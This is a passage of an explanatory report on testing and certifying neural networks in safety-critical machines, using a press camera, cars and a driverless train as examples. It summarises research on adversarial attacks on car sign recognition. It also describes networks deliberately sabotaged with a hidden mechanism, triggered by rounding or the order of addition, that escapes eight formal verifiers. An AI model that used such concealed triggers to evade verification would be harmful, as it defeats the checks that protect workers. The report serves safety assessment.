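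Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference from the earlier results. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's location, even if the sign had been visible for only one second. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes the car display a nonexistent sign has to work only once. When the researchers took memory into account in tests on six other networks, the average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent.

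The road tests fit this explanation less well. The one car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had such a memory. Memory probably makes hiding attacks harder to carry out in general, but something else must also differ between these cars, and outsiders cannot easily find out what.

The experiment gives an assessor good reason to test the complete device. The press resembles the cars with memory because one detection stops the ram, and later frames no longer matter. A patterned glove would have to fool the camera throughout the reach, so success rates for single frames would exaggerate the danger to the worker. Those rates would also understate how easily someone could stop production with a pattern that looks like a hand. But the car that failed shows that an assessor can't assume a commercial product is safer than a network in a laboratory.

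### Simulation and data from the field

Makers can reasonably reply to these large numbers that they don't have to stage every trial by hand. A computer can render millions of hands in different gloves and lighting, including in situations too dangerous to stage. Testers can also concentrate on the difficult cases. If oily lenses account for 1 percent of working time but most of the misses, testers can use oily lenses in half the trials and then give those results a weight of 1 percent. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes related methods that search for rare failures step by step and estimate how likely they are.

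A simulation measures the miss rate only in the simulated factory. If the software renders leather too smoothly, the true miss rate for leather gloves could remain unknown after 3 million faultless trials, and more trials would not help. Nessler and colleagues insist that a valid test rests on real data, but they allow some artificial examples if the tester can justify them mathematically for the application. A maker could stage a few thousand reaches in a real press, reproduce them in the simulation and compare the misses. Agreement would support the simulation for those conditions, though a few thousand reaches may contain no misses to compare.

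Data from machines in use avoids the problem of realism, and it accumulates quickly. A thousand presses that each work 4,000 hours a year together run for 3 million hours in nine months. However, this evidence arrives only after the sale, when workers' hands are already at risk. It also tends to leave out the most important events, because a camera that misses a hand does not record the failure, so the hour looks faultless unless someone is injured or reports a near miss.

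A maker could get around this by fitting the camera to presses that still have a light curtain. The curtain would stop the ram, the camera would only record when it would have done so, and staff would review every case where the curtain was interrupted and the camera did not respond. This could produce a lot of realistic evidence without relying on the camera to protect anyone. The maker would need customers willing to share video of their workers, and the hours would count in full only for the version of the network running at the time. Workers used to a curtain may also have learned to keep their hands out, and may behave differently once it is removed.

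## Can a mathematical proof replace testing?

A test of the press camera covers only the pictures the assessor tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, usually all inputs within a certain distance of one example. Suppose the camera correctly detects a hand in a picture. A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, might prove that the answer stays "hand" as long as no brightness value in the picture changes by more than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

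Even this small set is far too large to test in full. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each of them can fall by one step, rise by one step or stay the same, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits. A successful proof covers all of them, so the result needs no confidence level.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC (2023) published a methodology for such proofs as ISO/IEC 24029-2, in the same series as the overview of robustness and the draft on statistical methods. The assessor describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a precise statement about that function, and runs a verifier. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or no conclusion. An inconclusive result gives the assessor no basis for certifying the camera, even though the camera may be safe.

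For decisions such as "hand" or "no hand", ISO/IEC recommends proving stability, meaning that the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a stated set. The assessor has to define that set and the outputs allowed within it. Two networks can be compared only if they do the same task and their proofs cover the same set and objective. A press maker therefore can't fairly compare its proof for changes of four brightness steps with a rival's proof for changes of one step.

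A camera that never reports a hand counts as stable because its output never changes. For the method to work, someone must therefore know the correct answer in advance, at least for the example at the centre of the set.

A local proof covers inputs close to one example, and according to ISO/IEC it does not extend to other examples. A global proof covers all possible inputs but is harder to specify. It works best when each input has a meaning, as in a system that warns pilots of collisions, because engineers can then state the range of valid values for each input. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody can write down which combinations of brightness values show a hand.

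### A proof small enough to do by hand

Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, which could be the brightness of two pixels. It has two units. Each computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- score = h₁ − 0.5h₂

The output counts as safe if the score is positive. Here h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.7 and the score is 0.45. The verifier must check whether the score can drop to zero or below when both inputs vary a little.

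The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. It gets the lowest possible score by combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂.

| | Inputs vary by 0.1 | Inputs vary by 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| x₂ | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| h₁ | 0.50 to 1.10 | 0.44 to 1.16 |
| h₂ | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Lowest score by interval bounds | 0.05 | −0.03 |
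| True lowest score | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With changes of up to 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.05, so the network is provably safe. With changes of up to 0.12, the bound is −0.03, which does not prove safety, although the network is still safe. The bound is too low because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they were unrelated. They cannot reach their worst values together, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.38 and the highest h₂ requires it to be 0.62.

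Tighter methods track how the units depend on the inputs. In this example both sums stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂. Its lowest value is 1.5 × (0.38 − 0.32) = 0.09, which proves safety. In a larger network, some sums can be either positive or negative. No single straight line describes such a unit, so the verifier encloses ReLU between two lines. If a sum lies between −1 and 3, for example, the unit's output is never more than 0.75 × (sum + 1). This bound is exact at both ends but too high in between, and the looseness can build up from layer to layer. Engineers call this approach a relaxation because it replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose bounds are still valid.

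Branch and bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier has only interval bounds and splits the range of x₁ at 0.5. In the lower half, the score is at least 0.44 − 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.03. In the upper half, it is at least 0.68 − 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.21. Both are positive, so the proof that failed without the split now succeeds. Verifiers can also split on a unit, treating a negative sum and a positive sum as separate cases. Thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion combinations, although a good bound often eliminates many of them together.

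If the inputs can vary by 0.16, the network is no longer safe, so no method will find a proof. For example, at x₁ = 0.34 and x₂ = 0.36 the score is −0.03. The maker can examine this counterexample and perhaps retrain the network.

### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, an international competition. The latest round had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors.

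The same tool won a year earlier, and the table shows its results from that year on seven groups of tasks that were used again in 2026. The figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), so the newest tools may do better. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Network | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
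|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of picture | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of picture | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
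| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Large picture classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The tool settled every task for the largest network, but some of those tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 75 tasks undecided for the vision transformers. These were cut-down versions with two or three layers, but transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer tasks allowed each pixel to change by one step out of 255 and had a time limit of 100 seconds. The shares in the table do not apply to ordinary pictures, because the designers of several groups removed pictures that a simple method could already verify.

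The traffic-sign result shows that a network can be accurate in ordinary tests without being stable. The best of these networks recognised 96 percent of German signs, yet the verifier proved none of the 45 stability properties and found counterexamples to 43. An assessor could use a verifier this way to look for weaknesses, even if it cannot produce a proof. However, the road tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that such counterexamples might not make a complete car misread signs.

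The closest match to the press camera is an object detector. The property to be proved is that at least one box still locates the object when the pixels change. In 2025 the verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 tasks. But the pictures were only 52 by 52 pixels, and the designers had replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier.

Ladner and colleagues also include results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The first four networks in the results sort small pictures into ten classes. For changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the network with the highest certified accuracy classified 84 percent of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 percent.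 For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network's figures were only 57 percent and 35 percent. Telling a hand from an empty press should be easier than choosing among ten classes, so the press camera might do better. But these results suggest that makers may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to get a proof, and a less accurate press camera could miss more hands in everyday work.

The proofs also take a lot of computing. Across six networks, the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 2,994 of 60,000 pictures. On the worst network it ran out of time on 14 percent of the pictures, and one machine would spend more than 16 days on those failures.

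### Fog, gloves and unfamiliar hands

A grey glove changes thousands of brightness values, many of them by far more than 8 steps, so the picture of the gloved hand lies well outside the set that the proof covers. The same is true of pictures with fog, a strong shadow or oil on the lens.

The maker cannot solve this by allowing larger changes. Suppose a grey glove differs from the steel behind it by at most 20 brightness steps. If every pixel may change by 10 steps, a picture with the glove and one without it can both become the same picture, halfway between them. No network can give the right answer for both, so the stability property must fail for at least one of them. Real gloves and lighting change pictures by much more than 10 steps without hiding the hand from a person, so a limit on each pixel is a poor description of what varies in a factory.

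ISO/IEC recognises weather, pollution and lighting as conditions that change a system's inputs, and suggests verifying robustness against them through substitute specifications. The competition includes some examples, such as the tasks with indoor objects, where the camera may move and the designers calculated how far each pixel could vary as a result. This is much closer to what happens on a press, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A bracket knocked out of line will move the camera much further.

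Another group of tasks places a second network in front of the classifier. This network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that the classifier reads all of them correctly. Three tools settled all 72 of these tasks in 2025. A press maker could try the same with a network that draws gloves on bare hands. The proof would then cover every glove the generator can draw within a stated range of settings, which is more useful than a claim about single pixels. But no theorem guarantees that the generator draws gloves as they look in a real factory. Someone would have to compare its pictures with photographs, and that comparison would reintroduce the uncertainty that the proof removed.

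An unfamiliar hand causes a similar difficulty. A local proof starts from a picture the assessor already has. If none of the pictures shows a hand with a missing finger, which a press operator may well have, the proofs do not cover such a hand. The assessor can estimate how often the network gives a provably stable and correct answer in real use, but only by sampling pictures from real use, as in an ordinary statistical test. A proof makes each sampled picture more informative because it covers all the small changes around that picture, but it does not make the sample representative.

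Global proofs avoid the sampling problem when a network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks in the table have five inputs, all describing the state of the aircraft. On the press, a small network that uses a hand's distance and speed to decide when to brake might be a good candidate for such a proof. The proof would assume that the distance and speed, which come from the camera in this example, are correct.

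### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. The competition therefore includes tasks whose answers the designers know. In 2025, one group of these tasks consisted of 50 false properties, each with a counterexample that ordinary searches have trouble finding. The tool NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them, and the tool CORA for 18. Under one of the two scoring rules that year, these false proofs earned points. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples.

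An assessor who receives a proof from a maker would therefore want to know which verifier produced it and, ideally, check the result with a different one. A better solution, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that another program can check them. This may become more important as verifiers get easier to build. A team wrote vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

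The AI company Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI now also writes machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. Such proofs could rule out certain crashes in the program that loads the camera's pictures, but they could not establish that the network recognises a glove, because they concern code, not perception.

### Does the proof hold on the device?

Most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the chip on the press rounds its results. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit of 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of the operations can therefore change the answer, and chips that do many calculations in parallel may not always use the same order.

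In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this effect by adding a few detector units to a network that reads handwritten digits. The detectors compute sums like the one above, so their output depends on how precisely the device calculates or in what order it adds. When a detector responds, a hidden mechanism changes the network's answers. A verifier can miss the mechanism if its calculated bounds leave out the value that triggers the mechanism on the device.

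The modified networks normally read 98.11 percent of the digits correctly, but only 0.11 percent when the mechanism was active. Seemingly harmless settings could trigger it. On the same software and graphics processor, one network's accuracy was 0.11 percent when the processor handled pictures one at a time and 98.11 percent when it handled them in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tried eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition's winning tool. All eight missed the mechanism that responds to precision. They also missed the hardest of the three that respond to the order of addition, though they all caught the easiest. None of the eight test environments triggered the hardest mechanism, but the researchers argue that a verifier should still detect it because nobody can easily list every order a complex device might use.

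These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly built network. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are normally tiny, and a network whose lowest proved score is well above zero will probably behave on the device as it does in the proof. The danger is greater if the press maker buys the network from a supplier it has no particular reason to trust. Borderline cases also occur without sabotage. At the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers have since standardised the software versions used to check counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable but does not make them valid for other machines.

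Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the device, such as a fixed order of operations and known rounding rules. A press camera could meet these conditions more easily than a service running on many different servers, because the camera's maker chooses the chip and the software. The certificate would then have to name the chip, the software and the number format, and the proof would not automatically hold for a cheaper chip.

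### Networks stored with fewer bits

Small chips often run quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and power, so the rounding is much coarser. In the tiny network from before, let x₁ be 0.39 and x₂ be 0.32, which is within the range of 0.12 that the tighter methods proved safe. The exact score is 0.105. Suppose the chip rounds the output of each unit to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Then h₁ goes from 0.46 to 0.4 and h₂ from 0.71 to 0.8, and the score becomes 0, which no longer counts as safe. The proof is correct for the network with exact arithmetic, but it doesn't cover the rounded version that runs on the chip.

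One remedy is to verify the quantised network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for the usual properties, which compare weighted sums of inputs and outputs, this problem remains in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. Verification of ideal networks is in the same class, so sound tools for quantised networks should be feasible without fundamentally more computation. Properties that refer to individual bits can be harder to verify. The paper describes how the difficulty grows with network size, but does not provide a tool that a press maker could use today.

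Another remedy is to keep the proof about the ideal network and add a limit on how far rounding can move the score. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) examines this kind of error. In the tiny network, rounding changes each unit by at most 0.1 and therefore the score by at most 0.15. If the ideal score provably stays above 0.15, the quantised network is safe too. But this extra margin means the maker can claim less. The ideal network is safe as long as the inputs vary by less than 0.15, while this argument covers the quantised one only for changes of less than 0.1.

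## Can a product be certified without trusting its neural network?

Engineers usually deal with an unpredictable part by surrounding it with predictable ones. If a light curtain, a guard or a speed limit protects workers even when the neural network is wrong, the assessor can apply established rules to those parts and needs to know much less about the network. The IFA did this with the table saw, where the ordinary blade guard has to stay on. This approach works well when a simple device can provide the protection, but it can also remove much of the reason for using AI.

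### A press that stays safe when the camera is wrong

The press maker could keep the light curtain and add the camera. A safety controller, an ordinary computer without a neural network, receives signals from both and stops the ram if either detects a hand. The camera can trigger a stop but can never cancel one. An assessor can confirm this by checking the wiring and a short program, without looking at any pictures of hands.

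The curtain's protection is also easy to check. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the ram takes 0.15 seconds to stop after something breaks a beam, the hand travels 30 centimetres in that time. The curtain must therefore be at least 30 centimetres from the die, plus an allowance for how far fingers can reach before they break a beam.

Conventional programs can also monitor the camera:

| Plausibility check | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
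|---|---|---|
| Every picture must carry a new number | A frozen picture | A new picture that the network misreads |
| A mark on the press bed must appear in its usual place | A bracket out of line, a covered lens | Oil on another part of the lens |
| The network must answer within 50 milliseconds | A crashed computer | A wrong answer that arrives on time |

If a check fails, the controller puts the press into a safe state by stopping the ram and turning off the drive. This requires a brake that can stop the ram mid-cycle, so it doesn't work on a full-revolution press during a stroke.

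ISO and IEC describe monitors, limits and fallbacks of this kind in TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. A camera that misses a grey glove in an otherwise normal picture would pass every check in the table, and only the curtain would stop the ram.

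This design has a commercial drawback. The curtain cannot tell a hand from a sheet of metal, so the press stops for both, just as it did before the maker added the camera. To get any benefit in production, the maker would have to let the camera overrule the curtain when it detects only metal, and then the worker's safety would depend on the network again. TR 5469 describes the general problem that if the limits around an AI component are too simple, the whole system behaves like the limiter and the AI adds nothing.

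As a compromise, the controller could let the ram creep at 10 millimetres per second while the curtain is interrupted and the camera reports only metal. The ram would then take 5 seconds to close a 50-millimetre gap, which gives the worker some time to pull back. But the maker gives up speed, and the protection now depends partly on the worker's reaction.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in the product and by how far existing safety methods apply to it. The roles, called usage levels, run from A to D. The examples in the last column concern the press.

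| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The network alone decides whether to stop the ram |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system but is not part of it | A tool suggests code for the safety controller |
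| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The camera stops the ram early, so the curtain has to act less often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A camera on its own computer counts finished parts |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can cover what they miss. No known methods can do this for Class III. One component can contain technology of several classes. The ordinary program code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

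Role and class together determine what the maker has to show. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class. At the other levels, a Class II network must meet additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no acceptable route for a Class III network. TR 5469 also assumes that a network at levels A to C has stopped learning before anyone uses the product.

A press maker can therefore make certification easier without changing the network. The same network is at level A1 if the camera replaces the curtain, but at level C if the camera only supplements it. Level C includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical. Whether the A1 design is possible depends on whether the network is Class II or III. The classification does not settle this for a particular network, and a maker and an assessor could easily disagree about it.

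TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to replace it. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, and Part 3 will give examples. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, and BSI reports that its scope has not changed from TR 5469. The press maker would mainly gain a set of requirements that an assessor can check.

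Comments on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. As of early December, ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part of the series.

### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose the maker wants to remove the curtain and installs two cameras with separate networks, either of which can stop the ram. Each network misses 1 hand in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hand in 1 case in a million. The maker would then need about 3,000 trials without a miss to support the figure for each network, rather than 3 million to test the pair directly.

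But the multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. Let p be the miss rate of each network and β the share of its misses that come from a cause that defeats both. The chance that both miss is then:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the sum is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 1 in 20,000. When only 5 percent of misses have a shared cause, a joint miss is about 50 times more likely than if all misses were independent.

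| Share of misses with a common cause | Both networks miss about |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hand in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 hand in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 hand in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 hand in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 hand in 1,000 |

Better networks help less when some of their misses have a common cause. If each network missed only 1 hand in 10,000 and 5 percent of the misses still had a common cause, the pair would miss about 1 in 200,000. That is a tenfold improvement, whereas a pair of independent networks would improve a hundredfold. A third network would hardly help if the same causes made it miss too.

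Two networks tend to miss some of the same hands because certain hands are hard for both to detect. Suppose 1 reach in 100 involves a grey glove in dim light, and each network misses a tenth of these reaches and no others. Each network then misses 1 reach in 1,000 overall. Even if their mistakes on the difficult reaches are independent, both miss 1 reach in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million expected if their misses were independent across all reaches.

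Similar training makes this worse. If both networks learned from the same pictures and few of those showed grey gloves, both have the same gap. They may also have started from the same publicly available network, or learned from labels made under the same mistaken instructions. TR 5469 therefore recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most convincing for the press, because a light curtain works the same whatever the colour of the glove. But the camera and the curtain still rely on the same brake, and neither can protect anyone if it fails.

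An assessor can estimate how often both networks miss the same hand by collecting hands that the first network missed and checking whether the second detected them. If the second detects all of about 60 such hands, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 5 percent of the hands the first misses. If the first network misses 1 hand in 1,000, finding 60 misses takes about 60,000 reaches. That is far fewer than 3 million, but it only supports a claim that the pair misses no more than 1 hand in 20,000.

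A second channel also causes more needless stops. If each network stops the press needlessly once in 1,000 strokes, the pair does so up to twice as often. The maker could require both networks to agree before the ram stops, which would remove most of the needless stops. But the press would then fail to stop whenever either network missed the hand, which could happen up to 1 time in 500.

### The safety case

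Someone has to judge whether the curtain, the camera, the checks and the brake are enough together. Makers present their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a worker can feed metal into this press by hand without an unacceptable risk of injury. Narrower claims support it, for example that the ram stops within 0.15 seconds and that the camera cannot cancel a stop. Each claim needs evidence, such as measured stopping times or a wiring diagram.

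The assessor looks for missing hazards and for evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for. If the case relies on two networks and multiplies their miss rates, the assessor should ask for evidence that the misses are independent. A case that relies on the curtain for protection does not need to claim independence. The assessor therefore also has a shorter argument to check when the design depends less on the network.

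UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Unlike UL 3115, it is a consensus standard. The maker has to produce a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including hazards, sensors, machine learning and maintenance. An independent assessor examines the safety case. The list makes it harder for the maker to omit an inconvenient hazard. But UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so the maker has to propose and defend its own measure of acceptable safety.

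ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It also requires a safety argument and organises the work that supplies the evidence, from choosing an AI method and collecting data to safety analysis and testing. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) points out that it does not specify any AI safety requirements for the system itself. Two car makers could therefore follow the same process and accept different rates of failing to detect pedestrians. In February 2026, a list of new projects from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) included proposals for two parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

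A safety case can also become too large for anyone to judge with confidence. Zeller and Schnitzer cite one for a pedestrian emergency braking system with very restricted operating conditions. They call the argument huge and find it unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough.

### The safe.trAIn project

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to develop a safety case for a driverless regional train. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025, with public funding and 16 partners led by Siemens. The AI had to detect people and large obstacles on the track, which is normally the driver's job. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against machine learning at safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4, so the partners had to justify departing from it.

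*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a design for a driverless regional train that combines cameras with laser scanners and AI with conventional detection methods, and uses monitors to look for faults. The safety case rested on this diversity of sensors and methods, a controlled development process, tests, monitoring in service, and an understanding of why the AI reaches its decisions. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS led the development of the safety case and drew it as a diagram of claims and evidence.

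For the AI components, the partners used a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). They compiled a list of 22 concerns specific to AI, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. For each concern, the method requires narrower goals that fit the product, checkable requirements, and evidence. A regional train, for example, must be robust to fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens acknowledge that setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because a concern's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

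The project could not show that it had dealt sufficiently with four of the concerns:

- differences between artificial and real pictures
- unreliability in rare situations
- uncertainty in the AI's output
- changes in the data after the train enters service

The partners set aside a fifth concern, that the obstacles might change, reasoning that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is true of human bodies, but the things people ride or carry could change in that time.

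Three companies from the TÜV group of certifiers, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, took part and assessed the safety case. According to Meller and colleagues, the assessment found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. In TÜV Rheinland's own report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) is considerably more critical, judging the detection performance inadequate for the intended use and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres.

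These accounts are compatible, because both TÜV companies also thought the basic method was promising. The disagreement was mainly about how much the project had proved with it. Röhrig objected to the choice of thresholds, to the subjective reading of images that highlight what a network responded to, and to tests that might be too few or unrepresentative. He also reported that nobody had examined whether the software tools used to train the networks were reliable. An error in such a tool could affect the trained network unnoticed.

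Röhrig's most important criticism here is that the project considered dissimilar detection channels but did not implement them. The detectors that Meller and colleagues list for the prototype are all based on AI, although the design also included conventional ones. Röhrig also found it unclear whether combining the components improved performance. The project therefore provides little evidence on whether dissimilar channels can make an untrusted network acceptable, even though its argument depended on this.

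The project added a section to the usual railway safety report for uncertainties specific to AI, in particular dangerous failures that tests had revealed but developers could not fix. Röhrig concluded that assessing such systems depends less on checking against rules and more on the individual assessor's expertise. That makes two assessors more likely to reach different verdicts on the same product.

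The project issued no certificate. TÜV Rheinland, a partner in the consortium, led the work on the requirements for the safety case and then assessed the case. This is reasonable in research, but it would have been awkward for certification, because a certifier that helped to define an argument may find it harder to reject.

### When the check needs perception too

The light curtain works because the press has a small danger zone and a simple rule that nothing may enter it while the ram moves. A regional train has no equivalent. To check whether the network has missed a person 600 metres away, a second device has to recognise a person at that distance too. A laser scanner might detect an object without AI, but the system would still have to distinguish a child from a plastic bag. A conventional rule that stops the train for both could bring the service to a standstill.

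Railways usually solve this by changing the surroundings. Driverless metros have run for years, but on closed systems where obstacles are much less likely. Another solution is to run slowly. In the separate AutomatedTrain project, Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes tests of driverless shunting without passengers at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. A train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 62 metres to stop from that speed, and about 556 metres from 120 kilometres per hour. The shorter distance makes detection far easier, but a result at low speed does not carry over to a passenger train at full speed.

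The same problem arises with the press if workers hold the metal close to the die. The monitor must then distinguish fingers from metal, which a conventional sensor may not be able to do. TR 5469 allows makers to use a second AI system as the monitor, provided they consider how independent it is from the first. The assessor must then repeat the two-channel calculation, which depends on a shared miss rate that is difficult to establish.

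Some products also lack a safe state. A stopped press endangers nobody, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause a crash. A cautious monitor is then itself a hazard, so the safety case has to include evidence about false alarms as well as misses.

Even on the press, needless stops can undermine the protection. If the press makes 20 strokes a minute, the controller checks one picture per stroke, and the monitor rejects 1 picture in 100 as unfamiliar, the press stops on average once every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift. Workers who have to meet a production target may then look for a way to switch the monitor off.

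The same can happen to the curtain. Suppose the curtain and the camera each miss 1 hand in 1,000, independently, and someone bypasses the curtain for a tenth of the working time. The combined miss rate rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, because the camera works alone during that time. An assessor should therefore check how often the complete press stops needlessly in normal production, and how easily a worker could disable the parts that the safety case relies on.

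## How is human control tested?

"A person stays in control of the machine" is too vague to test. An assessor can break it into four claims: the person is informed that something is wrong, is informed in time to act, has a working means to act, and the machine responds as instructed. Article 14 of the AI Act lists similar abilities but no measurements, so the tests in this table are only examples of what an assessor could do at the press.

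| Claim | Test at the press | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| The person gets the information | Smear oil on the lens during normal work | Share of operators who notice the warning lamp |
| It arrives in time | Start a clock when the oil goes on | Seconds until each operator reaches for the stop button |
| The person has a working means to act | Ask operators of different heights, in gloves, to press the button from where they usually stand | Share who can reach and press it |
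| The machine obeys | Press the button at many points in the stroke | Milliseconds until the ram stops |

All four claims have to hold in the same emergency. If each holds 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all four hold about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

A test rig can press the stop button thousands of times to check that the machine stops, but testing people is harder. If 60 operators all stop the press in time, the calculation used for missed hands supports a claim that at most about 5 percent of similar operators would fail. Sixty trials with one operator would not support that claim. An operator who has seen the lamp light up once will also watch for it afterwards, so each person can be tested by surprise only once.

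Averages can mislead here too. Suppose 19 of 20 operators respond in 1 second and the last one takes 5 seconds. The average is 1.2 seconds, but if a press allows only that long for a response, one operator in twenty would not have enough time.

### What the draft European standard covers

The human oversight part of the European series, prEN 18229-3, became available as a draft on 7 August 2026. It has three categories of oversight measure. The examples for the press are illustrations, not quotations from the draft. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the table of contents is free.

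| Category | Possible use at the press | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An engineer examines last week's near misses | It comes too late for the workers involved |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A lamp lights when the camera's view is blocked, and the operator stops to clean the lens | Some faults trigger no alert, such as a missed grey glove |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches the press for the whole shift | The supervisor may be too slow or stop paying attention |

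According to the contents page from DIN, the draft also has requirements for four functions that let a person intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. An operator could disregard a message that the die is clear and check the die anyway. A supervisor could override the camera by keeping the press stopped even when it detects no hand. Reversing might mean raising the ram to free someone, though this cannot undo an injury. The safe state is a stopped ram with the drive off.

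On a press, a person should always be able to stop the ram, even when the camera detects no hand, but nobody should be able to keep the ram moving when the camera does detect one. Allowing both kinds of override would give people more control over the press but make it less safe for workers.

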